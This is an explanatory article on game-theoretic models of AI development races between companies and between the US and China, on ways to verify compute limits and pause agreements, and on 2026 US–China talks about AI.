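More enmity between teams raises the danger in every column. Adding teams also raises it, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

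In this model, information also raises the danger, because a team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. Arms control inspections could have the same effect, since they would tell each country how close the other is. But inspections could also expose cheating, a benefit the model leaves out because its teams choose their precautions once and cannot respond to each other.

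### When rivals can respond

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can adjust their speed at every moment, from a standstill to full speed. The level of AI that people can handle safely rises at a fixed fraction g of full speed. If the more capable firm exceeds that level, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the safe level rises.

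The result depends on the hazard, which is roughly the yearly chance of a disaster during a race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not.

Suppose α is 20 percent a year, β is 10 percent and safety advances at half of full speed. The two cutoffs are then 5 and 10 percent a year. At a hazard of 7 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects the other to keep racing can't bring that about by slowing down alone. If safety advances at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs fall to 2.5 and 5 percent, and a 7 percent hazard rules out constant racing. Faster safety research helps because firms then give up less growth by pacing.

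Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, during which a firm that cheats can build a lead. If the hazard in the example is 6 percent and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, they can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about two years. If the hazard is 5.5 percent, the limit falls to about one year. Inspections make restraint easier to sustain once rivals can respond to what they learn.

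Fudenberg and Koh's model describes companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for "pacing the frontier" in September 2026. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies.

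### Does a worse disaster deter a race?

If a disaster would be terrible enough, it seems that no sensible government would risk it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that this is wrong. He compares what a country gets by deploying a powerful AI first with what it gets if its rival does:

first = (1 − S)·π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

second = S·π·V − (1 − π)·D

V is the value of the AI, π is the probability that it is safe, D is each country's loss from a disaster, I is the investment and S is the share of the value that goes to the country in second place. The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. The country deploys as soon as V exceeds I / [(1 − 2S)·π], however large D is.

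Suppose the investment is $100 billion, a disaster would cost each country $5 trillion, the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and the loser of the race gets nothing. A country deploys once the AI is worth $125 billion, but it breaks even only at $1.375 trillion if it counts its own expected loss from a disaster. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where countries race even though they expect to end up worse off. If the cost of a disaster doubles, the top of the range rises to $2.625 trillion and the bottom stays at $125 billion.

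A country that distrusts its rival's precautions has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 percent, going first cuts its expected disaster losses by $500 billion. That is five times the investment, so the country would deploy its AI even if the AI brought no other benefit.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A racing state is more likely to win, but its AI has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster. A paused state's AI has none. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster costs C, and if the winner takes everything, losing safely is worth 0. For two equally capable states that are fairly sure how hard superintelligence is to build, their formulas give these results:

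| Cost of a disaster (C) | What each state does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Races whatever the other does |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Pauses even if the other races |

If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value, the cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 5.9. When one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the follower races to overtake it.

The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what restraint achieves. In Tan's model, a country that waits leaves its rival to deploy an equally dangerous AI, so its restraint protects nobody. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states that both pause remove the danger completely. Tan compares AI with nuclear weapons, where a country that does not launch a first strike keeps the peace, so the damage a war would do deters it from striking. If restraint worked that way for AI,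 the threshold for deploying in the dollar example would be $1.375 trillion instead of $125 billion. A verified agreement could make restraint work that way, because each country's pause would depend on the other's.

Each paper also has its own weak assumption. Tan assumes that second place is worth almost nothing, although Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier and found plenty of customers. He shows that sharing the gains would remove the suicide region, but in the dollar example the loser would need to be guaranteed 48 percent of them. Roussel and colleagues assume that the race ends when one state wins, but acknowledge that the loser might carry on and cause the disaster itself.

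They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They point to the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023, and to President Biden's order that year requiring developers to share safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest.

Tan thinks monitoring would calm the early part of a race, when each country can see that the other is years from success. Near the end it could do the opposite, because a country that sees its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe AI of its own.

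### What inspectors could check

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons to build checks around compute. Large clusters are easy to detect, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, which is harder to do with an algorithm. The US government tried and failed to restrict an encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed. Because so few companies make advanced chips, inspectors could also track the chips from the factory.

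However, inspectors who find a data centre may still not know what its chips are doing, and a government could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. It describes several kinds of check, but efficiency gains make all of them harder, as does training a single model across several sites.

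| Check | What efficiency gains do | What spread-out training does |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Make each chip the inspectors miss more useful | Lets missed chips at many sites work together |
| Inspecting data centres | Reduce the hidden chip time a banned model needs | Forces inspectors to cover small sites too |
| Checking chips' locations | Reduce the number of chips a cheat has to hide | Makes it less useful to know that chips are far apart |

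Suppose inspectors miss 50,000 H100s. If algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, after one year those chips can do what 140,000 could at the start, and after two years what 390,000 could. China's chips would be especially hard to count because nobody knows how many it has smuggled in, and the owners of smuggled chips have good reason not to declare them. Export controls help by concentrating compute in fewer countries, so fewer governments need to take part in an agreement.

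Inspectors could check how a data centre uses its chips by comparing its records with samples of its work. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. A data centre with 10,000 H100s can do about that many in a month. If inspectors can account for 90 percent of its chip time, a cheat would need about ten months to complete a banned run in the remaining 10 percent. A year later, better algorithms would cut the time needed to train an equally capable model to less than four months. Even without better algorithms, five such data centres could finish the original run in two months by pooling their unaccounted chip time.

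Checking the samples means rerunning some of a company's work, which could expose its secrets. Scher and Thiergart say this would require a data centre that both countries trust, which they call "a tall order".

Limiting the connections between groups of chips reveals less. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group but only a slow link to the outside. With a link of 100 megabits a second, a thousand people could read a model's answers as it writes them and use only about 2 percent of the capacity. But chips that train a large model together must keep exchanging updates to its parameters, and one full set of updates for a model with 400 billion parameters would take about 18 hours to send. Training methods that exchange updates less often, or compress them, weaken this check.

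A location check uses the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server's request within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server, since the signal travels both ways. The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracts the key can move the chip and have another device respond in its place. Older chips would need an additional processor to take part, and China would have to build the feature into Huawei's chips.

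*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, combines several of these ideas. It calls for continuous on-site checks of chip use and allows limits on the connections between chips. If inspectors still cannot rule out prohibited training, the chips must be switched off. A shutdown is the easiest state to verify, but it would be very expensive for the companies because they use the same chips to serve paying customers.

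Scher and Thiergart think governments could begin inspecting data centres immediately if they were willing to let each other in. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers would also help. Nearly everything else needs years of development, although they think one kind of tamper-proof monitor could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips.

### How long a pause could last

An agreement can become harder to keep even if neither country breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause in which both countries stop improving their AI but keep adding compute. In this case, the later the follower starts a secret programme, the more compute it has and the less time it needs to catch up with the paused leader.

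In Gan's main example the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up. About four-fifths of its progress at first comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. If a follower gets u times as much progress from the leader as from its own research, and its own research speed is constant, then

catch-up time = lead × (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

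When u = 3.9, the catch-up time is twice the lead. In the example, compute doubles every six months. The follower could catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year pause and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause, even though the visible gap between the two countries has not changed.

Gan then asks whether the countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 from a pause that both respect and 1.0 from an open race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out before it catches up. If the other country finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being discovered in time reaches about 32 percent (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5). As the catch-up time gets shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance that high, which costs more. Neither country will pay more for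 monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Each country's cost of enough monitoring | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The gain ends at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement can last until month 31.8. After that, too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a country that cheats to catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement cannot start. A leader that needs two months to restart its programme can rely on the agreement only until month 10.9.

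Both countries can also agree to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause. This makes cooperation more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5. For comparison, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–China pause from 2035 to 2040.

These dates are not forecasts. Gan takes the six-month lag, the 12-month catch-up time and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's scenario. He chose the values of winning and surviving himself, and says no evidence guides them. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. When he uses the scenario's own much higher risks in the game, the leader would at first rather stay paused than join a dangerous race, so its threat to restart is not credible and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

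Gan also assumes that a follower wins if it overtakes the paused leader. But in his simulation, the follower is still slower at research after overtaking, and the leader reaches the final stage first once it restarts. The follower's temporary lead matters only if it can do something decisive while it is ahead.

The benefit of a pause is just as uncertain. If the first country to finish can make the world safe, a two-year pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 7 percent. If the other country continues and can still cause a disaster, the chance is still 79 percent.

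### What the clock means for chip controls

Keeping the follower short of compute gives the leader more time to respond. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and the agreement could not begin at Gan's main estimate of the cost. It could begin at half that cost, but his formula implies it would last only about five months.

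In Gan's model, the follower does only as much research of its own as 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would allow. China may already be closer to the United States than that. Earlier estimates put China's new compute in 2026 at roughly 6 to 14 percent of America's, if the United States receives three-quarters of Nvidia's output. If the follower in the model does as much research of its own as about 7 percent of the leader's compute would allow, the agreement lasts until month 8.0.

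This supports export controls, but tightening them further delays the follower only slightly. When Gan cuts the follower's own research speed by a quarter, its catch-up time rises from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, so protecting algorithms and preventing distillation could help at least as much as withholding chips. He does not estimate what either policy would cost.

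Controls can also make the follower less willing to cooperate. In the main example, each country expects half the control over the future if they race openly. If the follower expects only 45 percent, it gains less from a fair agreement, but successful cheating is worth as much as before. The agreement then ends at month 10.8, or at month 2.9 if the follower expects 40 percent. A policy that slowed China slightly but convinced its leaders that they would lose an open race could therefore shorten an agreement.

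Limiting compute growth in both countries would address the cause more directly. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement in the main example ends at month 10.9. If neither country could install more chips during the pause, the follower's catch-up time would not fall below its starting level, except through better algorithms. Inspectors could check such a freeze at the chip factories, which would be easier than checking what millions of installed chips are doing. But the freeze would be costly for companies that have committed hundreds of billions of dollars to future equipment, and China would have to accept being behind in compute while it lasted.

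### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi have discussed AI several times in 2026 without agreeing to limit it. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) described their May meeting in Beijing as probably the first of four that year, and judged that Xi wanted to extend the trade truce and avoid new tariffs and export controls. China therefore has a reason to keep talking even if it does not want to pause AI development.

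The Washington summit in September produced the AI safety channel. The two governments said it would handle AI-related incidents and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. Analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The channel can help if an AI system causes an accident that looks like an attack, but it does not give either country a way to check what the other is building.

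Three days later, on 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Nvidia and Meta committed to four layers of safety controls and audits by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord has no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI.

In a companion paper about competing companies, Gan finds that the accord would not slow them down. In his model, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, but would take 69 months under a common limit on research. Each company knows that delay would make a catastrophe less likely, but a company that delayed would bear the commercial cost of falling behind while sharing the benefit with the others. Audits would not change that choice. Even if every company had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would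 fall only from 75 percent to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under the common limit. These figures depend on the same scenario as his paper on agreements between countries.

A binding speed limit on American companies alone could backfire. In Gan's model of the two countries, a monthly ceiling on the leader's risk raises the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 percent to 97 percent if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when AI is most dangerous, and the follower catches up. Other designs work better. For example, the chance falls to 41 percent if the leader limits research to 5 percent of its compute and uses 25 percent for safety throughout.

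Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the US rule on remote access to chips took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He said the agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, in which he wanted American companies to keep their lead. He also said China had ordered few H200s.

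The promise on military decisions could reduce the risk of accidental war without slowing AI development. It would be hard to verify by monitoring compute, because the same chips can run a system that recommends strikes to an officer or one that orders them without human approval. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they are expected to discuss import duties and the future of the tariff truce.
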